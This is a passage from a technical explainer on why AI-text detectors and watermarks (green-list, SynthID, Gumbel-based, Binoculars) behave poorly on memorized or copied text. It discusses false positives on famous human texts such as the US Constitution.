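Real models memorize repeated text more than unique text, so what they memorize is not a random sample of human writing. Kandpal and colleagues found that the models they tested generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If people reproduced the two in proportion to the number of copies, they would write the repeated sequence only ten times as often. The likelihood ratio of model to human origin would then be about 100 times as high for the repeated sequence as for the unique one.

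Under random copying, a text that the model would never have composed itself has a likelihood ratio of exactly m. Because m is below 1, a person is always the more likely source of such a text in a stream with equal numbers of human and model documents. But a famous passage can have a ratio far above 1. Suppose a model outputs a well-known software licence in 200 of every 10,000 documents, and people post it in 1 of every 10,000. A detector that always flags the licence catches 2% of the model's output and adds only 0.01 percentage points to its false positive rate.

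In such a case, TV need not shrink by the factor (1 − m) and may not shrink at all. The detector's average scores would look excellent, yet it would flag every person who posted the licence. If people instead quote a passage more often than models do, the best test leans towards "human" and lets the model's copies through. To know which error the test would make on a particular passage, someone would have to count how often people and models each reproduce it.

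### Documents that are only partly copied

Most of the copied text in ordinary answers is mixed with text that the model composed. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, studied this by assuming that a share α of a model's sentences follow the human distribution. These might be stock phrases such as "Thank you for your letter" as well as memorized text. The number of sentences that even the best detector needs then grows in proportion to

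1 / ((1 − α)² δ²)

where δ is the TV between human sentences and the model's other sentences. If a tenth of the sentences are human-like, the detector needs about 23% more text. If half are, it needs four times as much. The full formula has further terms for sentences that depend on one another.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they ran a detector on short stretches of a document, removed those it confidently rated human, and ran it again on the rest. On student essays, this raised the average detection rate of an OpenAI classifier from 70% to 82%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Other detectors gained less, and one did not improve on news articles. The method can't help with a document copied from beginning to end, because removing the human-like text would leave nothing to judge.

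Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, considered the worst case, in which someone chooses the replacements to defeat detection. Suppose that in every context, a human writer gives each possible token at least half the probability the model gives it. Replacing half of the model's tokens with carefully chosen ones can then make its output match that writer's exactly, and no test can tell the two apart, however long the text is. If the replaced share is too small to make the output match any human writer's, some test has error rates that approach zero as the text gets longer.

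When Li and colleagues replaced 20% of each machine-written text with human passages, the detection rate of Binoculars, a likelihood-based detector, fell from 92.0% to 58.8% at a target false positive rate of 5%. Limiting how much any single token could count as evidence of human writing raised the rate to 85.7%. Memorized passages would probably reduce detection less, because Binoculars treats improbable words as a sign of human writing, and few words in a memorized passage are improbable under the model that memorized it.

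### Machine-written or memorized

Membership inference is the task of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers use it to look for copyrighted works and leaked personal information. In *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026) proved that, under idealized conditions, the best statistic for this task is the same likelihood ratio, P_M(x)/P_Q(x).

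For detection, this follows directly from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For membership inference, the proof compares two ways in which developers could have assembled a training set of N texts. In the first, they drew all N at random from human writing. In the second, they included x on purpose and drew the other N − 1 at random. The proof assumes a model of unlimited capacity that fits its training data perfectly, so that P_M(x) is simply the share of training texts identical to x. If x occurs k times, P_M(x) = k/N. The probability of finding k copies in the second case, divided by the probability in the first, is

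k / (N × P_Q(x)) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

Suppose the training set has a million texts and people write x once in every million. We would expect one copy by chance. Finding three copies is three times as likely if the developers included x on purpose.

A perfect fit is a strong assumption. A model that fits its training data perfectly gives zero probability to any other text, so all of its output is memorized. Real models generate mostly new text. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically train on the data only once, and that other statistics may then work better for membership inference.

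They also tested 15 methods on both tasks and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and it rose to 0.78 among the ten methods that were best at membership inference. Binoculars, designed as a detector, had the best average score on both tasks. But almost nothing worked well for membership inference. On Wikipedia text, with the largest model tested, using the model's loss (its average surprise at each token) gave an AUROC of 0.565, where 0.5 is guessing, and the detector Fast-DetectGPT reached only 0.629. With scores this low, small differences can change a ranking. The correlation supports the idea that the two tasks use similar evidence, but it doesn't show that any method can reliably identify training data.

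In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) showed what happens when the two tasks get mixed up. They applied five membership tests to GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model whose training data are public. On human-written Wikipedia text, the loss test had an AUROC of 0.66, so it usually rated training texts as more familiar to the model than texts it wasn't trained on. They then replaced the texts outside the training data with machine-written ones, giving Llama 3.1 8B the first 30 tokens of each original to continue.

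The AUROC fell to 0.20, meaning that in four out of five comparisons the test rated the new machine-written text as more likely to be training data than text GPT-Neo had trained on. The AUROC was 0.39 with continuations by GPT-3.5. Naseh and Mireshghallah conclude that such tests confuse "machine-generated" with "machine-memorized" text, since both kinds are easy for a model to predict.

They name one exception, a test that divides the model's loss by the size of the compressed text, which stayed above 0.5 throughout. Their results also contain a partial exception, a test that compares the model's loss with another model's, which stayed above 0.5 for several sources of machine text. Both tests adjust for how predictable a text is in general, which is roughly the purpose of the denominator in the likelihood ratio.

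Even a perfect test of whether a passage was in a model's training data would not show who produced a given copy. A person can copy out a passage that was in the data, and a model can output one that was not. In another experiment in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers took passages that a model could recite, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of the removed passages word for word.

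## Why watermarks fail on memorized text

Watermarks change which words a model outputs, so they can avoid the limits of tests that use only the wording. But they need more than one plausible next token to choose from, and in a memorized passage the model usually has only one.

### The green-list watermark

In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software does the following for each new token:

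1. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total gives the probabilities.
2. A hash function turns the previous token into a number, which the software uses to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list. The same previous token always produces the same two lists.
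4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. Relative to the red tokens, this multiplies each green token's probability by α = e^δ.
5. The software samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, α is about 7.4. If the green and red tokens started with half the probability each, the green ones would end up with 88%.

Counting the green tokens afterwards doesn't require the model. If G of a text's T tokens are green, its score is

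z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what is expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. With γ = 0.5, 200 tokens of unmarked text contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text of this length needs about 128 green tokens to reach a score of 4, the strict threshold mentioned earlier.

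Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that never outputs a red token. It needs only 16 tokens to reach a score of 4, but it damages the text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the strict version would forbid it whenever it fell on the red list. Adding a constant to the logits avoids this problem because a nearly certain token stays nearly certain on either list, but memorized text goes unmarked for the same reason.

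### When only one token is possible

To predict how strong the mark will be, Kirchenbauer and colleagues define a quantity called spike entropy. For a model that gives token k a probability of p_k, it is

S = Σ p_k / (1 + c·p_k), where c = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + (α − 1)γ)

Spike entropy, like ordinary entropy, is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, c is 0.76, and spike entropy is 0.568 if one token has all the probability and close to 1 if the probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. In the textbook example, the four options after "So long and thanks for" have a spike entropy of 0.80.

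The formula comes from calculating how often the model will output a green token. Token k has a chance γ of being on the green list. If it is, its new probability is α·p_k divided by the total for all tokens after the adjustment. On average, a share γ of the remaining probability, 1 − p_k, is also green, so the average total is

α·p_k + (1 − p_k)(αγ + 1 − γ) = 1 + (α − 1)γ + (α − 1)(1 − γ)p_k

Dividing by the average total can only underestimate the average result, because 1/x is a convex function. Multiplying by γ and adding up over all tokens gives a lower bound:

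P(green) ≥ [γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ)] × S

At these settings the factor in brackets is 0.881. The texts in the main experiment had 200 tokens and an average spike entropy of 0.807, so the bound predicts at least 142 green tokens. The actual average was 159.5, which gives a score of 8.4.

Now suppose the model has only one possible next token, so that its probability is 1. Then S = 1/(1 + c), and the bound becomes

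γα / (1 + (α − 1)γ + (α − 1)(1 − γ)) = γα / α = γ

Here the bound is exact, because the model outputs the same token whichever list it is on. If every token is certain, the expected green count is γT, or 100 out of 200 tokens, so the expected score is zero, as it is for human writing.

The green lists depend only on the words, so a model's verbatim copy of an article has the same green tokens as the article and gets the same score. Increasing δ makes an exact copy less likely, but it can't change the score of a copy the model still produces. Any extra green tokens must come from places where the output differs from its source.

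Such departures are rare in well-memorized text. If the model gives the correct token a 99% probability at every step and spreads the remaining 1% thinly across other tokens, the expected share of green tokens is 51.8%. The output would need to be about 13,000 tokens long to reach an expected score of 4, compared with about 45 tokens for the average text in the experiment. Greedy decoding would produce no departures, because adding 2 to another token's logit can't displace a token with more than 88% of the probability.

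### The sports report

The experiment used OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, and prompts cut from news articles. The watermark test detected 98.4% of about 500 outputs. The misses, about eight, were all in the quarter of outputs with the lowest spike entropy.

The sports report mentioned at the start had the lowest score. In it, a defender named Galvin recalls his club's previous season, and the prompt stops mid-quotation. The model continued "we copped a few floggings with all those juniors blokes coming in", repeating the original's mistake in "juniors blokes". The continuation's spike entropy was 0.58, just above the minimum of 0.568, and its score was −1.13, which means about 92 of its 200 tokens were green.

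The watermark made almost no difference to the output. The appendix includes what the model wrote from the same prompt without a watermark, and the printed part has the same words as the watermarked version. The unwatermarked text scored −1.27, or about 91 green tokens.

The paper includes only the first few lines of each output, which isn't enough to show whether the model copied the article for all 200 tokens. Both outputs differ from the article at one point, where they open a new quotation and the article has a word in capitals. But a larger model gave the watermarked output a perplexity of 1.04, or a probability of about 96% per token, so the output must have been highly predictable throughout.

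Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that undetected texts "typically involve data memorization", though elsewhere they call this observation anecdotal. The five lowest-scoring outputs, which they print in the appendix, give it only limited support:

| Subject of the output | Spike entropy | Score without watermark | Score with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports report | 0.58 | −1.27 | −1.13 |
| Ice hockey bulletin | 0.62 | −0.99 | 2.40 |
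| Share price ratings | 0.66 | −2.55 | 2.83 |
| Snow sports results | 0.70 | −0.71 | 2.83 |
| Political commentary | 0.61 | 0.99 | 2.83 |

Only the sports report visibly copies the original article. The hockey and share price texts follow rigid templates with new names and numbers, and the other two continue differently from their originals. They could still contain text memorized from elsewhere, which the researchers did not search for. The sports report showed no sign of a watermark, but the other four texts scored well above chance, so they carried a watermark too weak to pass the threshold.

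The test still caught about 94% of the outputs in the lowest quarter by entropy, including two of the five lowest. Those two had fallen into loops. One repeated "Haley's, 77" over and over and scored 11.17. The test probably counted the same green tokens again at every repetition. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair of tokens only once, because otherwise a human text with many repetitions, such as a song with a long refrain, could score high by chance.

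### Documents that mix copied and new text

Suppose a document contains 100 tokens the model composed freely and 100 it recited from memory. At the average rate in the experiment, about 80 of the free tokens are green. About 50 of the memorized tokens are green by chance, so the total is 130 out of 200 and the score is about 4.2. With 300 memorized tokens instead of 100, the total is 230 out of 400 and the score is about 3.0, below the threshold.

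The 100 free tokens would have scored almost 6 on their own. They contribute about 30 extra green tokens however much copied text surrounds them, but the standard deviation grows with the square root of the document's length. With these numbers, the expected score falls below 4 once the document has more than about 120 memorized tokens. Because scores vary around their expected values, the test would catch the first document about 59% of the time and the second about 14%.

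These figures are for one scheme and one small model. Another common mixture is text that a person wrote and a model then edited, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a review of text watermarking, notes that few error rates have been published for it.

### SynthID-Text and other designs

Google uses a different scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe how it chooses each token through a knockout tournament in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to make a random seed. Each of a series of functions uses the seed to assign every token a 0 or a 1. The software then draws candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In the first round, the first function decides each match. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are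 broken at random. The second function decides the next round, and so on until one token is left. Three rounds require eight candidates, and most of the experiments used the equivalent of 30 rounds.

The winning tokens tend to have more 1s than chance predicts, and the detector averages these values over the text. But if the model gives one token all the probability, every candidate is that token. It wins whatever its values are, so the average stays at the chance level.

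Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament can't favour high-scoring tokens when a model almost always gives the same response. They add that larger models tend to have lower entropy, and that training a model on human feedback can lower it further. So the 98.4% detection rate for OPT-1.3B may not hold for current chatbots, even on text they compose themselves.

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) says the watermark is less effective on prompts such as a question about the capital of France or a request to "recite a William Wordsworth poem". The post gives no detection rate for recited poems. SynthID-Text may mark Gemini API output as well as chatbot output, since a correction in a Google developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, says that it does.

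Another family of watermarks uses a method called Gumbel-max sampling. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on it for a watermark developed at Meta. The software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1. It then outputs the token with the highest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text, which averages 1 per token in unmarked writing. For a marked text of T tokens, the expected total is at least

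T + (π²/6 − 1)H

where H is the text's total entropy, measured with natural logarithms. If H is zero, the guaranteed excess disappears, and since the model then has no choice of tokens, the expected total is exactly T.

This limit is general, because a watermark can't affect a model's output when only one output is possible. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) states that nobody can distinguish a deterministic model's watermarked text from its unwatermarked text.

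*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) measured a more gradual decline in watermark detection when entropy is low but not zero. Detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate for the fifth of prompts that allowed the least varied responses than for the fifth that allowed the most. Combining the watermark test with other detectors improved accuracy at every level of entropy. One of those detectors, a trained classifier, was almost equally accurate at all levels. But these were ordinary prompts, so the classifier was mostly judging wording that a model had composed, and its accuracy is weak evidence that it could detect copied human prose.

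### Detectors that allow for entropy

A detector can give less weight to tokens that the watermark could hardly have influenced. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, keep the green-list scheme but give each token a weight W, equal to its spike entropy minus the minimum possible value. A token that was certain gets a weight of zero. The new score is

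z′ = (Σ_green W − γΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ)ΣW²)

where the first sum covers only the green tokens. If all weights are equal, this is the original score.

They tested the method on computer code, which has low entropy because syntax restricts what can come next, and on news text. An earlier method, SWEET, leaves out tokens below an entropy threshold and treats the rest equally. With 1% of human texts wrongly flagged, the detection rates were:

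| Text | Original test | SWEET | Weighted by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval problems) | 33.1% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| Code (MBPP problems) | 11.5% | 40.9% | 56.7% |
| News | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |

Weighting would also help with the mixed documents described above. If the 300 memorized tokens have weights near zero, they barely lower the score, which returns to almost 6. When the whole text is memorized, though, almost all the weights are near zero, and the result depends on the few tokens that weren't nearly certain. If every token was certain, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

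The detector calculates the weights from how certain the model was when it wrote each token, and that certainty depends on the prompt. When Lu and colleagues replaced the prompts for the MBPP problems with a generic one, the weighted test lost about two-thirds of its advantage over the original test in F1, a score that penalizes both missed texts and false alarms.

The model used to estimate entropy matters too. To save computing power, Sander and colleagues use one with 0.8 billion parameters for text generated by a model with 27 billion. This works well for ordinary answers. But if the large model has memorized a passage and the small one has not, the small model will assign probability to many tokens where the large one had only one likely option. The copied tokens would then get substantial weights and dilute the score again. Their main tests used answers to everyday questions, which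 wouldn't reveal this problem.

Leaving out low-entropy tokens helps less in some other settings. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) examines watermarks that a model adds by rewriting an existing text. The researchers had a model rephrase 100 texts by Charles Dickens and looked for an entropy threshold that would improve detection. In many configurations, no threshold improved detection by more than 5% on at least half of the texts, and the gain never exceeded 20%. A model has choices when rewriting a text that it lacks when reciting one, but rewriting also replaces Dickens's wording.

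Another approach is to test parts of a document separately. Sander and colleagues search overlapping windows of 50 tokens, 100 tokens and so on, doubling the length each time. Testing more windows makes a high score by chance more likely, so they require stronger evidence as the number of windows grows. In one experiment, they placed 400 watermarked tokens in unmarked Wikipedia text. Testing the whole document at once failed beyond about 4,000 tokens, but the window search still found the watermark in a document of 12,000 tokens.

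In the example with 100 free and 300 memorized tokens, a window covering only the free tokens would score almost 6, high enough to remain significant after correcting for a search of a few dozen windows. This works only if the free tokens are together. When Sander and colleagues split their 400 marked tokens into five separate pieces of about 80, detection got worse because each piece was too short. Detection would be harder still in an answer that joins copied passages with brief linking phrases, and a fully copied answer has no marked window to find.

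The guarantees of cryptographic watermarks have the same limit. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir (2023), describes a scheme that aims to make marked output impossible to distinguish in practice from unmarked output without the secret key. The scheme guarantees detection only if the output contains enough "empirical entropy", the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. If such a scheme needs 128 bits, then 128 tokens with a probability of one half are enough, because each supplies one bit. Tokens with a probability of 99% supply about 0.0145 bits each, so the scheme would need roughly 8,800 of them.

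### Strong watermarks as a brake on copying

A provider can also make the watermark strong enough that the model departs from the memorized text. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this reduces the model's chance of outputting passages from its training data.

With the strict version of the green list, the model can output a passage only if every token in it is green. At γ = 0.5, a given 100-token passage has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being all green. Even with a billion such passages in the training data, the chance of producing any of them would be below 10⁻²¹.

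For the version that only favours green tokens, the researchers mainly used δ = 10. They tested Llama 30B on 32-word Wikipedia excerpts that had very likely been in its training data. The green-list watermark multiplied the excerpts' average perplexity by about 32 and the lowest perplexity of any excerpt by 4.3. A 4.3-fold increase compounds with each token, so a 32-token excerpt becomes more than 10²⁰ times less likely.

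Strength makes an enormous difference to these results. An increase of 10 in a logit multiplies a token's relative probability by about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for the δ = 2 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main experiment. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also trained Llama 7B further on book excerpts and repeated one of them up to 50 times. They then measured how many times less likely the watermark made that excerpt, running each test with 20 random seeds and reporting the smallest reduction. These are their results for the green-list scheme, depending on the length of the prompt:

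| Watermark strength (δ) | Reduction for an excerpt repeated 50 times |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 5 times |
| 5 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ times |
| 10 | 10¹⁹⁹ to 10²⁴⁵ times |

At δ = 2, then, the watermark may do little to stop the model from reciting a heavily memorized excerpt. The earlier example, in which the model gives each correct token a 99% probability, leads to a similar figure. If half of the passage's tokens are red, a watermark of this strength lowers the chance of reciting 100 tokens from about 37% to about 9%, and any copies the model still produces carry no watermark.

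Excerpts that appeared only once in the additional training became at least 10⁵⁷ times less likely at δ = 2. That reduction has little practical value, because the model already has almost no chance of outputting a long passage word for word when it has barely learned it.

Changing the logits can reduce copying without leaving a detectable mark. When the researchers replaced the watermark with equally strong random changes to the logits, the average perplexity of the Wikipedia excerpts rose by about as much. A strong watermark also made it harder to tell whether a text had been in the training data, lowering the AUROC of membership tests by up to 16.4 percentage points. When the tester used the green lists to correct for the watermark, one of these tests usually regained some accuracy.

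Strong watermarks also make ordinary writing worse. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call the effect on quality moderate, because the perplexity of freely generated text rose more slowly with watermark strength than the perplexity of the training passages. "Moderate" seems to understate the effect at a strength of δ = 10. Suppose "Obama" has a 99.9% probability after "Barack" but is on the red list, and green tokens have half of the remaining 0.1%. With plain random sampling, the model would then output "Obama" only about 8% of the time. The bias toward green tokens that breaks up a memorized paragraph also breaks up names, idioms and correct answers to factual questions.

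Google chose to protect quality when it deployed a watermark in Gemini. In a live experiment covering about 20 million Gemini responses, Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Averaged over the random seeds, the deployed version gives each complete response the same probability it would have without a watermark, so on average it does not make Gemini any less likely to recite a memorized poem.

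## Why likelihood-based detectors flag memorized text

Reciting a memorized passage makes a model's output harder to detect with a watermark test but easier to detect with a likelihood-based detector, which flags text that is highly predictable to a model. Few texts are as predictable to a model as a passage it has memorized. The *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt, for example, has a perplexity of about 1.01 under Llama 3.1 8B. Text that the model composes by random sampling usually has a higher perplexity, because sampling sometimes picks a less probable token.

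A detector that uses this model would flag both a chatbot reciting *Alice* and a student quoting it, since the words are the same.

### Founding documents flagged as AI

In April 2023, a screenshot spread on social media showing that GPTZero, a commercial detector, had rated part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reports that another detector, ZeroGPT, also attributed the text to AI, that OpenAI's classifier rated it "unclear", and that passages from the Bible had similar results. The Dallas Express recounts an October 2024 report that ZeroGPT had rated the Declaration of Independence 97.93% AI-generated.

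Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, told Ars Technica that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of many models, so the models learn to generate similar text. GPTZero predicts which text a model is likely to generate, so it flags the Constitution.

Emi (2025) offers a similar explanation in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*. Emi used GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of each part of the Declaration. It was low throughout and lowest in the first sentence, which people quote most. An opening sentence is normally harder to predict than later ones because the model has little context, so this pattern suggests that GPT-2 had memorized the text. Emi works for Pangram, which sells a trained classifier that competes with perplexity-based detectors, but the explanation agrees with research on repetition and memorization. Pangram reports that perplexity-based detectors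 also flag Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*.

Formal style could also explain some of these flags. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) tested whether several scores rate formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing. Perplexity did so in 67.5% of comparisons, and a score based on how highly the model ranks each token did so in 90.7%. The blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors* reports that ZeroGPT also flagged the Texas Declaration of Independence. It is less famous than the U.S. Declaration but similar in style, so either memorization or style could explain the flag.

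### How Binoculars works

A plain perplexity threshold also fails because the detector sees an answer without its prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a paragraph GPT-4 wrote when asked about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes the paragraph fairly predictable. Without the request, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable pair, and the high perplexity suggests a human author.

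Their detector, Binoculars, compares the text's perplexity with the perplexity to expect if a model had chosen the next token at each point. It uses two closely related open models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, as follows:

1. Falcon-7B-Instruct assigns a probability p to each token in the text. The average of −ln p is the text's log-perplexity.
2. At each position, Falcon-7B assigns its own probabilities to every possible next token. The software uses them to calculate the average −ln p that Falcon-7B-Instruct would give if Falcon-7B chose the token.
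3. The average of these values over the text is the log cross-perplexity.
4. The software divides the log-perplexity by the log cross-perplexity. If the result is below 0.901, the text counts as machine-written.

As a formula, with i for the position and v for each token in the vocabulary:

B = Σᵢ −ln pᵢ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ −qᵢ(v) ln pᵢ(v)

Here p stands for the probabilities from Falcon-7B-Instruct, q for those from Falcon-7B, and xᵢ for the token that actually appears.

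The capybara paragraph has a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity must be about 3.0. Human text scores about 1 on average. The paragraph's wording is unusual, but still more predictable than the models' own choices would have been. Across several types of document, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts when Hans and colleagues allowed it to flag 0.01% of human texts.

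### Why the division does not remove the effect

Memorization lowers both numbers in the ratio, so one might expect them to cancel out. They don't, because the log-perplexity falls faster. Suppose the two models agree exactly and consider only two possible tokens at each step. The log cross-perplexity then equals the entropy of their predictions. If every token in the text is the one the models have memorized, the score depends on how certain they are:

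| Probability of each correct token | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the models still assign a 1% probability to the other token, which would add 4.6 to the total each time it appeared. This 1% chance accounts for most of the cross-perplexity. But an exact copy of the memorized text never contains the other token, so its perplexity stays far below the cross-perplexity.

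The likelihood ratio discussed earlier would instead divide by how often people write the passage. Cross-perplexity measures only how uncertain the models are at each point, not how often people quote the Constitution.

The division does help with formal style. In Smirnov's test, Binoculars rated the formal human text as more machine-like in only 45.4% of comparisons. So if Binoculars flags the Constitution, memorization is a better explanation than formal style.

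### The test on famous texts

Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 texts that models were likely to have memorized:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| *Cosmos* series, excerpt | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
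| Oscar Wilde quotation | 2.92 | 3.08 | 0.95 | Human |
| *White Night*, excerpt | 2.69 | 2.81 | 0.96 | Human |
| "Wish You Were Here" | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.96 | Human |
| *Harry Potter*, excerpt | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
| *Crime and Punishment*, excerpt | 2.88 | 2.91 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

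Three of the 11 texts scored below the threshold, with the Constitution lowest. A text's fame doesn't reliably indicate whether the Falcon models memorized it. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, Falcon-7B-Instruct gave the Constitution's tokens an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 51%. The average for the *Cosmos* excerpt was about 9%, similar to the averages for several texts that weren't flagged. Memorization is therefore a convincing explanation for the other two flags but a doubtful one for *Cosmos*.

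Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" had nearly as low a perplexity as Martin Luther King's speech, but Binoculars labels it human. Hans and colleagues call that label confident, although the song's score of 0.917 is only just above the threshold of 0.901. "To Fall in Love with You", which Dylan never released, had the highest score of all.

Eleven hand-picked texts can't establish an error rate for famous writing, but they show why a false positive rate of 0.01% on ordinary documents may not apply to writing that quotes the Constitution.

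### When a flag on memorized text is acceptable

Binoculars measures how likely a language model is to generate a text, and Hans and colleagues argue that flagging memorized text is consistent with this. People wrote the Constitution, for example, but a model is also likely to generate it. Hans and colleagues consider such flags acceptable, or even desirable, in plagiarism detection, but undesirable when a developer wants to remove machine-written text from training data.

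The argument that these flags help detect plagiarism is only partly convincing. A student who submits King's speech as original work has copied it, whether from a book or from a chatbot, so the flag points to a real problem. But the detector would also flag a student who quotes the speech with proper attribution. Even for the student who copied, "AI-generated" may be the wrong accusation. A teacher needs to find the source to tell these cases apart, which a perplexity score doesn't identify.

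A training data filter based on Binoculars could delete the Constitution and King's speech, although both are human writing that a developer would want to keep. Unlike removing duplicates, which leaves one copy of a text, this filter could remove every copy.

Emi asks whether publishers who let AI companies collect their articles should worry that detectors will later flag those articles. Memorization depends strongly on repetition, so a single appearance in the training data probably has little effect, but an article copied across hundreds of websites is at greater risk. Emi also says that perplexity-based detectors very often flag Wikipedia, though its regular style may contribute as much as memorized wording does.

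### Old texts as proof of human authorship

To measure false positives, researchers need text that people certainly wrote, so they usually choose text old enough to rule out AI. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on 3,811 Kazakh passages from Wikipedia, news sites, other web pages and student work posted online, all published before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. But text that old has also had years to end up in training data. Ozaman warns that the models used for scoring may have been trained on some of these passages, which could make human text look machine-written.

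For the likelihood-based detectors, Ozaman set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a separate set of human passages as old as those in the test. If the scoring model had memorized some of those passages, their low scores would lower the threshold, and the detector would miss more machine text. It would also falsely flag new human writing less often than the test suggests. This wouldn't show up in the test, because all its human passages date from the same period.

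The best of these detectors, Binoculars with two Gemma 4 models, caught 50.3% of passages from the study's four main generators. No other score caught more than 23.7%. The choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice of formula. With two Qwen3 models, Binoculars did no better than guessing. These results don't show how much of the poor detection is due to memorized human text.

Wikipedia passages triggered more false positives than news articles in seven of the eight main combinations of scoring model and formula. With Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, Binoculars flagged 2.6% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.4% of the news articles. This is a weak hint that memorization contributes to false positives, since the models may have memorized more of Wikipedia, but encyclopedic prose may simply be more predictable. Human text written after the scoring model's training cutoff would help separate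 the two explanations. Ozaman leaves supervised writing sessions, which could supply such text, to future work.

### Lists of exempt texts

A developer could avoid flagging the Constitution by having the software first check each text against a list of known human texts and return "human" for any match. To build the list, the developer could run the detector on an archive older than language models and add every text it flags. These texts would all be false positives, and many would be passages that the scoring model has memorized.

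The list removes these false positives, but it also clears every model output that copies a listed text, because a match doesn't show who produced the copy. In the earlier example, three documents on a website consist of the same passage, two from a model and one from a person. Adding the passage to the list raises the detector's mistakes from one to two, because it no longer flags the person's document but now misses both of the model's.

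Whether the list is worth using depends on who is likely to submit the text. In a history class, most copies of the Constitution probably come from students quoting it, so the list would prevent many false accusations and let little AI text through. A platform looking for automated accounts could miss more. Barmina and colleagues found that much of what their models recited without a prompt was software licences and other boilerplate, which a developer would have good reason to list.

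If one match with the list clears a whole document, someone could paste a paragraph of the Constitution into an AI-written essay and pass. It would be safer to remove the matching passages and score only the rest. If the whole document were copied, nothing would remain to score, and the detector should report "known text, origin unknown".

Deciding how closely the text must match is also difficult. If the software requires an exact match, a different edition or a changed comma can bring back the false positive, but if it allows more differences, it may also clear text that a model has rewritten.

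GPTZero publicly describes its current detector as a deep-learning model trained on human and AI text, and the description doesn't mention an exemption list. The company puts the detector's false positive rate below 0.03%. Neither the 2023 screenshots nor this average rate shows how the current version treats the Constitution.

### How memorized text can still pass as human

A likelihood-based detector flags a passage because its own scoring model assigns the wording a high probability. That scoring model may have memorized very different texts from the model that output the passage. When a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities, the detector has to use an open model instead. Koike and colleagues, for example, scored text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 with two open models, one with 160 million parameters and one with about 3 billion. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models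 memorize more of the same training data, so a small scoring model will probably miss much of the memorized text that a large chatbot can reproduce.

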